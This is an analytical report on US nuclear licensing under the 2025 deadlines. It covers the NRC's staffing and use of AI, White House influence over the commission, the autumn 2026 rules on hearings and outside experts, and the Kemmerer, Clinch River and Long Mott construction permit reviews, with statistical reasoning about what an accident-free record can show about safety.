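The NRC also hopes that artificial intelligence will make up for some of the missing staff. In June 2026 Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said AI was already shortening reviews while the NRC tested how far it could improve regulatory work (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

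AI could plausibly save months of review time. Reactor applications run to thousands of pages, and an AI model can search them, find how the NRC handled a similar question before, and draft the routine parts of a safety evaluation. Finding old decisions is especially useful to an agency whose longest-serving employees have just retired.

It is harder to tell how much of the time saved is due to AI. Review times were falling before AI tools could have made much difference, and the NRC has since also changed its schedules, teams and procedures. Its quarterly reports to Congress have no section on AI, so readers can't use them to separate the effect of AI from the effects of these other changes. A randomized trial on license amendments could separate them.

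The time saved also depends on how thoroughly people check the AI model's output. Suppose a specialist takes 100 hours to research and write a section of a safety evaluation. If an AI model drafts it and the specialist spends 30 hours checking the draft against the application, the NRC saves 70 hours. If the specialist only skims the draft for five hours, the NRC saves 95. The second method looks better in a report that counts only hours, but it would give the NRC much weaker grounds for its finding.

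The safety evaluation is supposed to record the staff's own findings, so a reviewer has to be able to defend every conclusion, including those an AI model drafted. A reviewer can catch a false statement by looking up the page it came from. An omission, such as NuScale's boron problem, is harder to notice, because the reviewer has to know the design well enough to think of a possible accident that is missing from the draft.

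AI could also make reviews more thorough by comparing every number in one chapter with every number in another, a check that hurried specialists may skip. But experienced engineers still have to decide whether an inconsistency matters, so AI can probably replace junior work more easily than the work of the experienced people the NRC has been losing. If the agency then trains fewer juniors, it will have fewer experts later.

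Based on the capacity calculation, AI and all other improvements together would have to cut the hours per license by about a third from the past average for 190 people to handle seven combined licenses. To handle 20 licenses, the same staff would need a cut of about three-quarters.

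## Whether the regulator can still refuse or delay

Even a fully staffed NRC gives the public little assurance if it cannot turn an application down. In the sense that matters for the deadlines, the NRC is independent if it can in practice refuse or delay a license when the evidence is too weak, even when the president or another department wants it approved.

For the NRC to refuse an application, a reviewer has to write that the evidence falls short, managers have to back that finding, and the commissioners have to accept it. The ACRS and the judges in contested hearings can support a worried reviewer from outside this chain of command. The White House has gained influence over the top of the chain since early 2025, and in autumn 2026 the NRC issued three rules that affect reviewers, judges and outside experts.

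### Commissioners and the White House

Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, on June 13, 2025, three weeks after signing the order on the NRC. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026, E&E News) reports that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce and called the firing illegal. By statute, a president needs cause to remove a commissioner. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep similarly protected members of two other agencies out of office while they sued. That December it heard arguments on whether Congress may set such limits at all.

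The firing changed who controlled the commission. Democrats held three of the five seats when Trump took office, and without the firing they would have kept their majority until June 2027, when the first of the other Democrats' terms ends (Nuclear News, *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"*, 2025). Republicans have held the majority since December 2025. Nothing suggests that Hanson was fired over a reactor application, but the remaining commissioners now know how quickly they could be removed.

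The White House also reviews the NRC's rules, through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA has long reviewed the rules of most federal agencies, and a February 2025 order extended the review to independent agencies such as the NRC. The NRC and OIRA now have to agree on a draft before the public sees it, and the NRC told E&E News that the president decides if they can't. One person familiar with the process said OIRA wanted "no daylight" between the White House and the agency.

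Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and wants faster licensing, objects that OIRA had never reviewed NRC rules and has no expertise in them. She also points out that the NRC can no longer publish the drafts its staff send to the commissioners or the commissioners' votes on them. The review can also be slow. Commissioners were ready to propose a rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but the draft was still at the White House the following February.

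OIRA reviews rules, not individual licenses, so it has no formal role in deciding whether the NRC approves a particular reactor. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. The article gives no example of the White House or the Energy Department changing a license decision.

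In December 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General listed modernizing regulation "while ensuring regulatory integrity" among the agency's five main challenges. Critics can fairly cite this as a mild warning. But the inspector general added that the challenges don't necessarily indicate problems, and the discussion of this one describes the new requirements without finding that anyone had improperly influenced a decision.

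### The Energy Department and the "rubber-stamp" remark

In 1974, Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation. Two people familiar with the NRC told Camacho about a steering committee that brings these functions closer together again. Its members include Michael King, the NRC's top staff official; David Taggart, the agency's general counsel, who had just come from the Energy Department; and Seth Cohen, a legal adviser still at that department. The committee gives the NRC staff feedback, proposes reforms and presses the commissioners to act on them.

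Five federal officials said that Adam Blake, whom the administration placed at the NRC as its government-efficiency lead, carries out the energy secretary's plans for nuclear policy. Two Energy Department officials said Blake has not told commissioners how to vote on specific items. That is some reassurance, but they work for the department whose influence is in question.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had wanted the NRC to relax rules she considered excessive, resigned in summer 2025, citing family reasons. Two people told Camacho that she had been furious after a White House meeting that put the energy secretary in charge. If they are right, even a commissioner who shared the administration's licensing aims objected to its methods.

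The best-known evidence of pressure is a remark from a meeting in early June 2025. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Seth Cohen had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" what the Energy and Defense Departments approved. Wright testified that he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed the proposal, and that Cohen wanted NRC staff to join the Energy Department's process so that both agencies could review a design at the same time. Earlier press reports, summarized in Nuclear News, placed a similar remark in May and attributed it to a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency.

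Wright's account carries more weight because he gave it publicly to a Senate committee and had little to gain by embarrassing the administration that had made him chairman. The other account fits the guidance the NRC issued afterward, in January 2026. That guidance lets NRC staff observe a developer's work with the other departments, ask questions and give safety feedback, while each agency still makes its own decision. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, called the guidance a "good thing" but said the real test will come when the NRC considers a design that another department has already approved.

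### Reusing another department's approval

The first of the three autumn rules makes that test more likely. The developer of an unusual reactor has to show that its safety features will work. NRC rules already allowed developers to do this through analysis and tests or with a prototype plant. Under the rule the NRC finalized on October 22, they can also cite an earlier authorization from the Energy Department or the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The design must have been tested and have shown that it can function safely.

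The applicant still has to meet every NRC requirement. It must explain how the earlier authorization satisfies each rule it is cited for, and address any changes to the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. The NRC received 136 comments on its proposal and clarified the applicant's duties in response, according to an agency announcement in Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

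Nieh told reporters that the rule is "not a shortcut". According to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), he said NRC reviews could be stricter than the other departments' on earthquakes, tornadoes and the effects of a severe accident outside the plant. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists responded that the NRC must keep making its own safety decisions. He said its procedures, despite their flaws, are "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the other two departments.

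Both men could be right, depending on what reviewers take from the Energy Department. A measurement of how a fuel behaves at 1,000 degrees is equally useful whoever made it, provided the experiment was sound. A conclusion that a reactor is safe enough also depends on what the reactor was for and how many people lived nearby. The rule lets applicants cite the department's authorization as well as the data behind it. A reviewer who disagrees with the authorization may then have to argue, in effect, that the department was wrong, and make that argument to managers who work with the department on the steering committee.

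The executive order goes further than the rule because it would limit the NRC's review to new risks. A safety evaluation can show whether the staff checked the old test conditions against the new plant, and so used the other department's work as evidence. If they mainly recorded that the department had approved the design, their review was close to automatic approval.

### Hearings that start before the review ends

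The second rule concerns contested hearings. Until now, judges generally waited for the staff to finish the technical review before taking up the evidence. Under the rule announced on October 30, they start as soon as practicable after admitting an objection, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Each hearing notice will include a completion date. Cases follow one of three tracks depending on complexity. The NRC expects most to take about a year and the simplest about six months.

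The standards for getting a license stay the same. The March proposal also kept independent legal and technical judges, as American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports. Nieh said the final rule "preserves public participation". Most of the saving comes from no longer waiting. The staff's estimates for the proposal, in American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*, were:

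| Stage | Before | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a hearing and ruling on the request | 5.5 months | 4 months or less |
| Waiting between that ruling and the evidence | A year or more | None |
| Hearing the evidence | 9 months | 4 to 5 months |

The staff put the total saving at about $9 million a year.

An early hearing can improve safety. If a local group finds a real flaw in month five, the company can still change the design cheaply and the staff have time to look into it. But the group has to argue its case before the staff have made their findings. If the year runs from a notice issued soon after acceptance, a typical hearing would end around month 13, while the safety evaluation may not come out until month 18. The group would then have to file a late objection to anything troubling in the evaluation.

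The March proposal would have made late objections harder to use. After a set time, an objector would have had to meet the test for reopening a closed record, which requires evidence likely to change the result. Filing a late objection would not by itself have stopped the NRC from issuing the license. The law firm Pillsbury (2026), which has litigated such cases for more than 60 years, supported the proposal's goals but warned of "potentially counterproductive outcomes".

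The NRC has changed the mandatory hearing much more drastically. It used to follow the staff's review, to confirm that the review was adequate (Exchange Monitor, 2026). Since June 2026 it has been a public meeting, normally held near the proposed site about 30 days after the NRC accepts the application. The commission has delegated it to the executive director for operations, who runs the staff, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC introduces major overhaul of mandatory hearings for reactor licensing* (2026). In April the NRC (2026) had already deleted rules that specified which environmental findings presiding officers make at hearings.

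Neighbors may well get more out of a meeting in month one, when their questions can still influence the review, but they can't use it to check work the staff will do over the following 17 months. Burdick and colleagues found that the old hearings changed little, but the hearings may have given reviewers a reason to write findings they could defend.

### A narrower role for the outside experts

The third rule, announced on November 12, limits the ACRS to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" ones. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. Comments close on December 17, and the rule would take effect on February 1, 2027. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, gives the most detailed account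 of the rule's text.

Gayed lists several tasks that the committee would lose. The NRC expects 85 license renewals and would no longer have to send them to the committee. The committee would stop its three-yearly review of the agency's safety research, and it could no longer begin a general study without the commission's approval. It would also no longer review emergency planning, physical security or routine radiation protection.

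The committee keeps the duties Congress gave it. It must still review construction permits and operating licenses, and according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* it must advise on hazards and proposed safety standards. The commission can also still ask for its opinion on an unusual license renewal. A year earlier, the NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025) had already applied the order's limit to the committee's meetings.

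The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports him saying that the rule reflects the committee's mission to advise on the safety of advanced reactors. His support is some evidence in the rule's favor because he knows how the members spend their time, but he was unlikely to criticize the rule in the NRC's own press release.

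Supporters also argue that the committee added little when it reviewed familiar plants. Gayed describes it as a second regulator that repeated work the staff had already finished. This is plausible because a second review of a well-understood plant will usually confirm the first. A count of the changes made because of the committee's renewal reviews would be better evidence than Gayed's description.

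The expected savings from renewals are small. At 87.5 hours each, 85 renewals come to about 7,400 hours, or five years of work for one employee at the NRC's figure of 1,481 hours of direct work a year. Nearly all of the hours saved, 73,100, come from ending the research reviews. Waiting for the committee may delay a renewal by more than the 87.5 hours of work, but the NRC could also have solved that scheduling problem by having the committee start earlier.

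A renewal review mainly examines how a plant has aged, and a plant with a familiar design can still deteriorate in unexpected ways. Davis-Besse had a well-known type of reactor when corrosion ate through most of the thickness of its lid. The staff will still do the renewal review, but one fewer group of experts will be checking for problems they missed.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can raise safety concerns under deadline pressure. Its July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, supported the NRC's broad licensing overhaul but warned that the overhaul's breadth and speed could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities.

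Under the draft guidance, companies calculate how much radiation would escape if safety equipment failed widely. The guidance covers a loss of cooling, but the committee could not tell whether it also covers a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction, which could be much worse in some microreactors. Other guidance treats any reactor that meets the older licensing rules as having enough layers of protection. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC wrote those rules for them, but saw no evident reason why it should hold for advanced designs.

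The committee could still write such a letter under the new rule, because the law calls for its advice on safety standards. The rule does more to limit the committee's power to raise questions on its own initiative. Until now, it could study a general hazard without being asked, recommend a rule and require the commission to reply within 90 days.

### Presidential control and the legal standard

The case for presidential control rests on democratic accountability. "Adequate protection" has no numerical definition, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much to spend reducing it, which is partly a political judgment. Voters can remove a president who allows unsafe reactors or keeps useful ones from opening, but they can't remove a commissioner. According to the inspector general, White House review is similarly meant to make agencies more accountable and to apply federal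 law more consistently.

Supporters add that none of the three autumn rules changes the legal standard for a license. If a president ordered the NRC to approve a reactor that failed the standard, the license would be unlawful and opponents could challenge it in court.

Critics reply that a standard protects safety only if the people applying it are free to do so. The NRC let Davis-Besse keep running in 2001 under the same standard. Courts offer limited help because judges usually defer to an agency on technical questions. Judges can see that the safety evaluation contains a finding, but not whether its author would have written a different one without pressure.

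The argument from democracy also depends on voters knowing who decided what, and White House review has made that harder. If OIRA removes a safety requirement from a draft, the public sees only the version without it. Supporters could answer much of this objection by going back to publishing the drafts and votes, which would take no power from the president.

The timing of elections is a harder problem to fix. A president can announce new reactors within one term, while a flaw that reviewers missed may not cause an accident for decades, if ever, so voters can reward speed long before they can punish a careless review. Commissioners also leave office long before most accidents would happen, but they have less to gain from announcing new reactors.

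On balance, the president has a good claim to control general policy, such as how much weight the NRC gives to the benefits of nuclear power, but a much weaker claim to decide whether the evidence for a particular reactor is good enough. Greenwald, although a reformer, wants to keep the NRC independent, partly because foreign buyers treat its license as a seal of approval.

### Signs that the NRC can still say no

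A refusal is the clearest sign of a regulator's independence. In January 2022 the NRC turned down a combined license for the Aurora, a microreactor that the California company Oklo wanted to build in Idaho, because of significant gaps in the company's information about possible accidents and about which equipment mattered for safety. The agency left Oklo free to apply again. A new application would be a revealing test of the NRC's independence, because Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board before joining the government.

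The NRC refused the application about 19 months after accepting it, only a month past the present 18-month limit. A deadline doesn't have to produce approvals, because the agency can also meet it by refusing. If some applications need more than 18 months, an independent agency will sometimes have to refuse one or finish late. An agency that never did either would have to be remarkably efficient, receive unusually strong applications, or be unable to refuse.

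It takes many decisions to tell these apart. If an independent NRC would refuse or delay a share *r* of its applications, the chance of seeing no such case in *n* decisions is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Share an independent NRC would refuse or delay | None in 7 decisions | None in 20 | None in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 70 percent | 36 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 48 percent | 12 percent | 0.2 percent |
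| 1 in 3 | 6 percent | 0.03 percent | Almost zero |

The shares are illustrative. Refusals are rare, partly because companies tend to withdraw weak applications, so seven approvals in a row would be almost no evidence that the NRC can no longer refuse. Extended schedules should be more common, at least for new designs, so it would take fewer reviews without one to raise suspicion. An extension is the most convincing evidence that the NRC can still delay when the agency attributes it to an unresolved safety question and the applicant is not at fault, because the agency then can't blame anyone else for missing the president's deadline.

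Staff disagreement gives earlier evidence. An NRC employee who disagrees with a document can decline to sign off on it and explain why, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. An employee can also file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision the agency has already made. In September 2026 the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked Nieh for every such objection to the changes made under the order, along with management's replies. They also requested the commissioners' vote sheets and the ACRS's letters (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Their request covers 27 new rules, so the answers would be better evidence of how the NRC rewrites its requirements than of how it handles individual licenses.

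The number of dissents is easy to misread. It can rise because decisions are getting worse or because employees trust the process more, and it can fall because people are afraid for their jobs. Managers' replies are more informative, because they show whether a manager takes a technical objection seriously, by answering with a calculation or changing the document, or just says that the schedule leaves no time.

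Commissioners can also depart from the staff's advice, and sometimes they should, as in the South Texas dispute over foreign control. It would be worrying if they approved a reactor without a technical explanation after the staff had found the safety evidence insufficient. Managers under pressure could also soften a finding before the commissioners see it. The vote would then match the staff's advice, and only earlier drafts or a written dissent would show that the advice had changed.

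## What happened in the reviews run under the 2025 deadlines

In 2026 the NRC issued construction permits for three new power plants: Kemmerer in Wyoming, Clinch River in Tennessee and Long Mott in Texas. The staff finished all three reviews by the dates it had set, two of them months early. The deadline was only one of several reasons for that speed. The reviews left a lot undecided, especially at Kemmerer.

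### Three ways to count the months

The NRC's milestones end at the final safety evaluation, and the order's limit ends at the final decision. A developer, however, waits from the day it files. The dates below come from NRC documents, except those for the last two steps at Long Mott, which come from *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (World Nuclear News, 2026) and *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase* (Patel, 2026).

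| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | March 28, 2024 | April 28 and May 20, 2025 | March 31, 2025 |
| Accepted | May 21, 2024 | July 9, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | December 1, 2025 | June 25, 2026 | October 30, 2026 |
| Permit | March 9, 2026 | September 29, 2026 | November 9, 2026 |
| Months from acceptance to evaluation | 18.4 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
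| Months from acceptance to permit | 21.6 | 14.7 | 17.9 |
| Months from first filing to permit | 23.4 | 17.1 | 19.3 |

The NRC advertises Kemmerer as an 18-month review, but it took almost 22 months if counted until the permit was issued, which would have missed the order's limit. However, the NRC had accepted the application a year before Trump signed the order, and its *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) says the review was outside the order's scope. The agency also accepted Long Mott's application 11 days before the order, though it set the schedule afterward. Only Clinch River's review began under the new limit, and it met that limit even when counted from filing.

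Long Mott received its permit three days before its 18-month deadline. The permit came ten days after the safety evaluation, compared with about three months at Kemmerer and Clinch River. Most of the difference is probably due to the NRC's decision to stop holding the mandatory hearing after the staff's review. With a three-month wait, Long Mott's review would have taken almost 21 months and missed the deadline.

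The NRC doesn't seem to have met its deadlines by delaying acceptance of applications. It accepted Kemmerer's application in 54 days, Long Mott's in 42, and Clinch River's 50 days after the second part arrived.

### What the NRC settled at Kemmerer

TerraPower designed the Kemmerer reactor, which uses liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat away from the fuel. A second sodium loop passes the heat to molten salt, which the plant can store and use later to make electricity. Sodium stays liquid at low pressure, so a leak would not burst out as it can in a water-cooled reactor. But sodium burns in air and reacts with water and concrete.

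The commissioners authorized the permit in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, adding that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design". A construction permit requires only reasonable assurance that the developer will answer the open safety questions by the end of construction.

The agency found that the site was suitable, that TerraPower's subsidiary was qualified to build the plant, and that the company's design criteria were acceptable. It also granted four exemptions from its rules, some of which it had written for water-cooled reactors. Nobody asked for a contested hearing. The commissioners held the mandatory hearing in writing and sent the staff and the company nine questions, including one on whether existing fire standards suit a sodium-cooled plant. Both answered that the standards were good enough for this stage.

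The review also led TerraPower to change the design. After the staff examined what an earthquake could do, the company revised how it classifies and protects some equipment and the pipes that contain sodium. This is good evidence that, even on the shorter schedule, reviewers were still finding problems and the company was still fixing them.

### What the NRC left for later

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the permit. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* also listed questions that need special attention before the plant can operate.

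| Issue | Position when the NRC issued the permit | Left for the operating license |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Several barriers instead of a conventional containment structure | Accident analyses showing that the barriers are good enough |
| Sodium fires | A preliminary layout based on existing fire codes | Models of how fires spread, final protection systems and a fire risk estimate |
| Sodium-salt heat exchanger | A concept, with research under way | Proof that the materials last and that the two fluids can't mix dangerously |
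| Cooling without power | Two separate systems | Tested models of the natural flow, and a way to keep long air passages clear |
| Sudden surge in the reaction | Two different ways to shut down the reactor | Proof that a surge violent enough to wreck the core is not credible |
| Earthquakes | A revised classification of equipment | A full earthquake risk estimate and the final design of the flexible supports under the reactor |

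The committee called the heat exchanger "one of the least mature elements of the plant". It also found that TerraPower's preliminary safety report did not discuss the uncertainties or available safety margins for some of the most complex calculations. One of these calculations concerns how the fuel rods bend as they heat up, which affects whether the reaction slows down or speeds up.

These gaps matter more because Kemmerer is the first power reactor whose whole safety case rests on risk estimates. The method TerraPower used allows less likely accidents to release more radiation. It sets no dose limit for accidents with a frequency below 5 in 10 million a year, though the company still has to consider whether they could be disastrous. The committee thought the safety report was unclear on how TerraPower would judge these accidents. The company answered that it would examine any accident more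 frequent than 1 in 10 million a year, and any rarer one that could give a person at the site boundary more than 1,000 rem in 30 days, though it had not found one that severe.

The risk estimate covers equipment failures and similar faults, both at full power and during shutdown, but not earthquakes, fires, floods or high winds. Leaving out fire is a large omission for a reactor whose coolant burns. The deadline did not cause these omissions, because the NRC had already accepted this approach for construction permits in guidance from March 2024.

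The committee had little time to influence the result. It sent its letter on November 16, 2025, and the staff finished the safety evaluation by the end of the month. The committee did not ask the staff for a formal reply, but a serious late objection would have been hard to resolve without missing the target date. TerraPower also replaced parts of two chapters of its safety report on November 19, after the committee had finished, though the changes may have been minor.

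### The permit conditions

NRC's *Construction Permit No. CPAR-1* contains several safety conditions. TerraPower's subsidiary must:

- map the rock exposed by the excavations for safety-related structures and tell the NRC when it can examine the results
- report every year on its research into the heat exchanger and into materials, starting by December 31, 2026
- by the same date, assess every way that important parts could degrade
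- tell the NRC when an internal panel meets to approve the safety analysis, and when the supporting documents will be ready
- before construction starts, put someone in charge of quality assurance who can act independently of cost and schedule

The company must satisfy only the last condition before it can start building. The others mostly require it to provide information. A report that the heat exchanger research is going badly does not stop construction, but the NRC can learn of the problem early and direct its inspectors accordingly.

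Even after issuing the permit, the NRC will not license the plant to operate until it finds that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety.

### The dispute over containment

The day after the NRC announced its safety evaluation, the Union of Concerned Scientists published *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025). In it, Edwin Lyman argued that the staff could finish the review so quickly only by ignoring serious safety issues or deferring them until it may be too late to fix them.

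Lyman's main example was containment. A conventional American reactor has a strong containment structure meant to hold in radioactive material after a meltdown. TerraPower instead plans a "functional containment", a series of barriers that includes the metal around the fuel, the reactor vessel and an enclosed space above it. Lyman pointed out that the NRC's staff "did not come to a final determination" on whether this is adequate. He argued that if the NRC later decides it isn't, adding a containment structure to a plant already under construction would be utterly impractical.

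The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was more optimistic about the same gap. It acknowledged that the barriers may leak more than those of earlier sodium reactors and that TerraPower classes some of them as non-safety equipment. But the reactor runs near atmospheric pressure, so little would push radioactive material out, and the committee expected the design's other improvements to more than make up for the weaker barriers. TerraPower argues that its metal fuel makes a violent surge unlikely even if some of the fuel melts. NRC chairman Ho Nieh called the review "rigorous and independent" when the commission authorized the permit.

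Lyman's explanation for the speed of the review is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. Most of the open questions depend on the final design and on experiments that will continue during construction, so the original 27-month review would not have answered them either. His warning about what happens next is much more convincing. TerraPower could have asked the NRC to approve particular design features along with the permit but did not, so the agency can still legally reject the containment, although in practice that would mean telling the owner of a $10 billion plant to rebuild it.

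The NRC may attach any condition it considers necessary, so it could have reduced this risk by forbidding TerraPower to build the structures around the reactor until the company had justified the barriers. This might have delayed construction, but the decision on containment would have come before changes became extremely expensive.

### Clinch River

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, plans to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River. The design, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, is new, but it is a boiling-water reactor, like many that have run in the United States for decades. TVA also had an early site permit from 2019, so the NRC had already studied the location.

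The staff planned to finish the safety evaluation in 17 months and took less than 12. According to the NRC, they had a nearly final version on May 29, 2026, five months ahead of schedule, and the final one 27 days later. They told TVA about the faster schedule and a smaller budget only a week before they finished. The new schedule therefore mostly reflected progress they had already made and can't have hurried them much.

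The safety evaluation found that the application met all the NRC's requirements for a construction permit. The agency held a public hearing in nearby Oak Ridge in August, then approved the permit in September. In the agency's announcement, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), Nieh described a decision "four months ahead of schedule" as typical of "the new NRC".

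Clinch River is good evidence that the NRC can review a water-cooled reactor on a known site in well under 18 months. The reviewers did not run out of time, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when they do.

### Long Mott

The Long Mott review comes closer to testing the limit. Dow plans to build four of X-energy's Xe-100 reactors at its chemical plant in Seadrift to supply steam and 320 megawatts of electricity. Helium cools the reactors, and the fuel consists of small uranium particles with protective coatings. The NRC had not issued a construction permit for a gas-cooled reactor of this kind in nearly 60 years.

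The staff examined the preliminary design, the accident analyses, the risk assessment and the research X-energy still has to do. They concluded that the plant and the site met the requirements for starting construction.

NRC's *ACRS New Reactors Subcommittee* (2026) lists a subcommittee meeting on Long Mott scheduled for September 15, 2026, about six weeks before the staff finished its review. At Kemmerer, the first subcommittee meeting came more than seven weeks before the safety evaluation, so the committee had slightly less time at Long Mott to get a problem fixed.

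The NRC shortened the environmental review by writing an environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. Its rules normally require a full statement for a new power reactor, and it issued exemptions with the assessment, as NRC's *Long Mott Energy, LLC; Long Mott Generating Station; Environmental Assessment* (2026) records. Michael King, the agency's top staff official, said the shorter form reflected the project's relatively low potential for environmental harm, which is plausible for a plant inside an existing chemical complex. The shorter review probably did little to speed up the permit, because the staff finished it in May, more than five months before the safety evaluation.

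Dragan Popovic, X-energy's chief global operating officer, instead attributed the result to the quality of the application, the rigor of the NRC's review and years of work by both sides. The company had been talking to the NRC about its technology since 2018, seven years before Dow's subsidiary applied.

### License renewals and power uprates

The NRC renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, within the order's limit for existing reactors. The last ten renewals it approved up to 2015 averaged 39 months. Part of the speedup came from practice. By December 2025, the NRC had renewed the licenses of 97 reactors and approved second renewals for 13. When the application is good and the owner answers questions promptly, it now aims to spend less than 14,000 hours on a renewal, which is a year of full-time work for nine or ten people.

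The agency has also cut its estimate of the work needed for a renewal's environmental review by roughly 30 percent. An old plant's surroundings may have changed little since the last review, so much of this saving could be harmless. But the reactor itself ages, so an earlier finding that a pipe was sound doesn't show that it still is.

Reductions of 40 to 47 percent had been reported for recent power uprates. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Earlier uprate reviews included long pauses while companies prepared their answers, so a review without pauses could look much faster even if the staff checked just as much. But fuel that runs at higher power also gives off more heat after a shutdown, which can leave operators less time to respond to an accident. Cutting hours from the analysis of that risk would therefore be worse than cutting months of waiting.

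### What explains the speed

The timing of the draft safety evaluations suggests that the deadline did not make reviewers write faster. The staff had completed Kemmerer's draft by February 26, 2025, according to Nuclear News' *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). That was nine months after acceptance and three months before the order. They finished Long Mott's draft nine and a half months after acceptance, with the deadline in force for nearly all of that time.

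The time between draft and final version shrank. During this stage, the staff settle the remaining questions while managers, lawyers and the ACRS check the work. The staff finished Kemmerer's draft with 18 months left in the original schedule. The NRC later moved the target from August 2026 to December 31, 2025, as ExchangeMonitor's *NRC issues final safety evaluation for TerraPower’s Kemmerer Unit 1* (2025) reports, and the staff finished a month before the new date. Long Mott went from draft to final version in eight months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance credits the order with the change in Kemmerer's schedule, while the staff credit methods they had already used in earlier reviews, and both are probably right.

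The budget suggests that most of Kemmerer's saving did not come from doing less work. The review took 33 percent less time than planned but only 11 percent fewer resources. The work done per month, compared with the plan, was therefore

0.89 × 27/18 = 1.34,

or about a third more. This counts against Lyman's claim that the staff curtailed the review, though not decisively, because the NRC's original estimates tend to be high.

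The staff did cut back some checking. They sent the agency's lawyers only parts of Kemmerer's safety evaluation, which they chose themselves according to risk, and they plan to do the same for other advanced reactors. They say this saved time "without shortcutting any safety aspects". Lawyers may notice when a finding doesn't support the conclusion the law requires, though they don't check whether a cooling system works. Kemmerer's environmental impact statement was also about a third of the usual length.

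Familiar technology best explains why the Clinch River review was faster than those for Kemmerer and Long Mott. All three reviews used similar methods, and both Clinch River and Long Mott had strict schedules from the start. Yet the staff needed about six months less for Clinch River, a water-cooled reactor on a site they already knew. Early talks also helped, but none of the usual measures captures how much. At Kemmerer, the staff reviewed 13 supporting technical reports alongside the application. If the NRC budgeted for those separately, the permit review's budget understates the total.

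Prompt answers from applicants also mattered, and the commissioners noted TerraPower's timely responses. An applicant with a construction site waiting has much more reason to reply quickly than the utilities that applied in the 2010s without firm plans to build.

### Reviews still under way

At the end of June 2026, the staff's schedules for most other new projects were shorter than 18 months. They allowed 15 months for an early site permit at Belews Creek in North Carolina, 16 months for a research microreactor at the University of Illinois, and only four months for renewing the certification of the AP1000 with the changes made during construction at Vogtle.

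The review of Fermi America's application for four AP1000 reactors in Texas is harder to time. The company filed the first part in June 2025 and the second in August, and the NRC accepted both that September. But the site-specific third part had not arrived by the end of June 2026, so the agency could not finish its acceptance review. If the 18 months begin only when the NRC accepts the last part, the staff may already have spent a year or more reviewing the first two. The official length of the review would then be a poor measure of how much time the NRC needs for a combined license.

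## Measures that would show whether safety was preserved

The 2026 permits showed that the NRC can finish reviews on schedule. It is harder to find out whether its reviewers missed anything, and an absence of accidents won't be conclusive for decades. Other measures could reveal this within a few years, but the NRC publishes only some of them, and in 2026 it changed how it counts several.

### Why an accident-free decade proves little

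The NRC (2026) had 95 reactors under its oversight in March, including Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted. That leaves 94. If each has a core damage frequency (the estimated yearly chance of serious fuel damage) of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents in ten years is

94 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.094.

The chance of no accident is e^(−0.094), or 91 percent. If the risk rises tenfold, the chance is still e^(−0.94), or 39 percent. New reactors provide even less evidence, because there will be few of them and their estimated risk is lower.

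| | 94 existing reactors, ten years | 20 new reactors, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected accidents | 0.094 | 0.001 |
| Chance of none | 91 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance of none at ten times the risk | 39 percent | 99 percent |
| Years until an accident is 95 percent likely at ten times the risk | 32 | 1,500 |

Someone who initially thinks a tenfold rise in risk is as likely as no change should still give the rise a 30 percent chance after ten years without an accident at the existing plants. Five years without an accident at the new plants should hardly change that person's estimate. An accident would be much stronger evidence, but its cause might be something no license reviewer could have caught.

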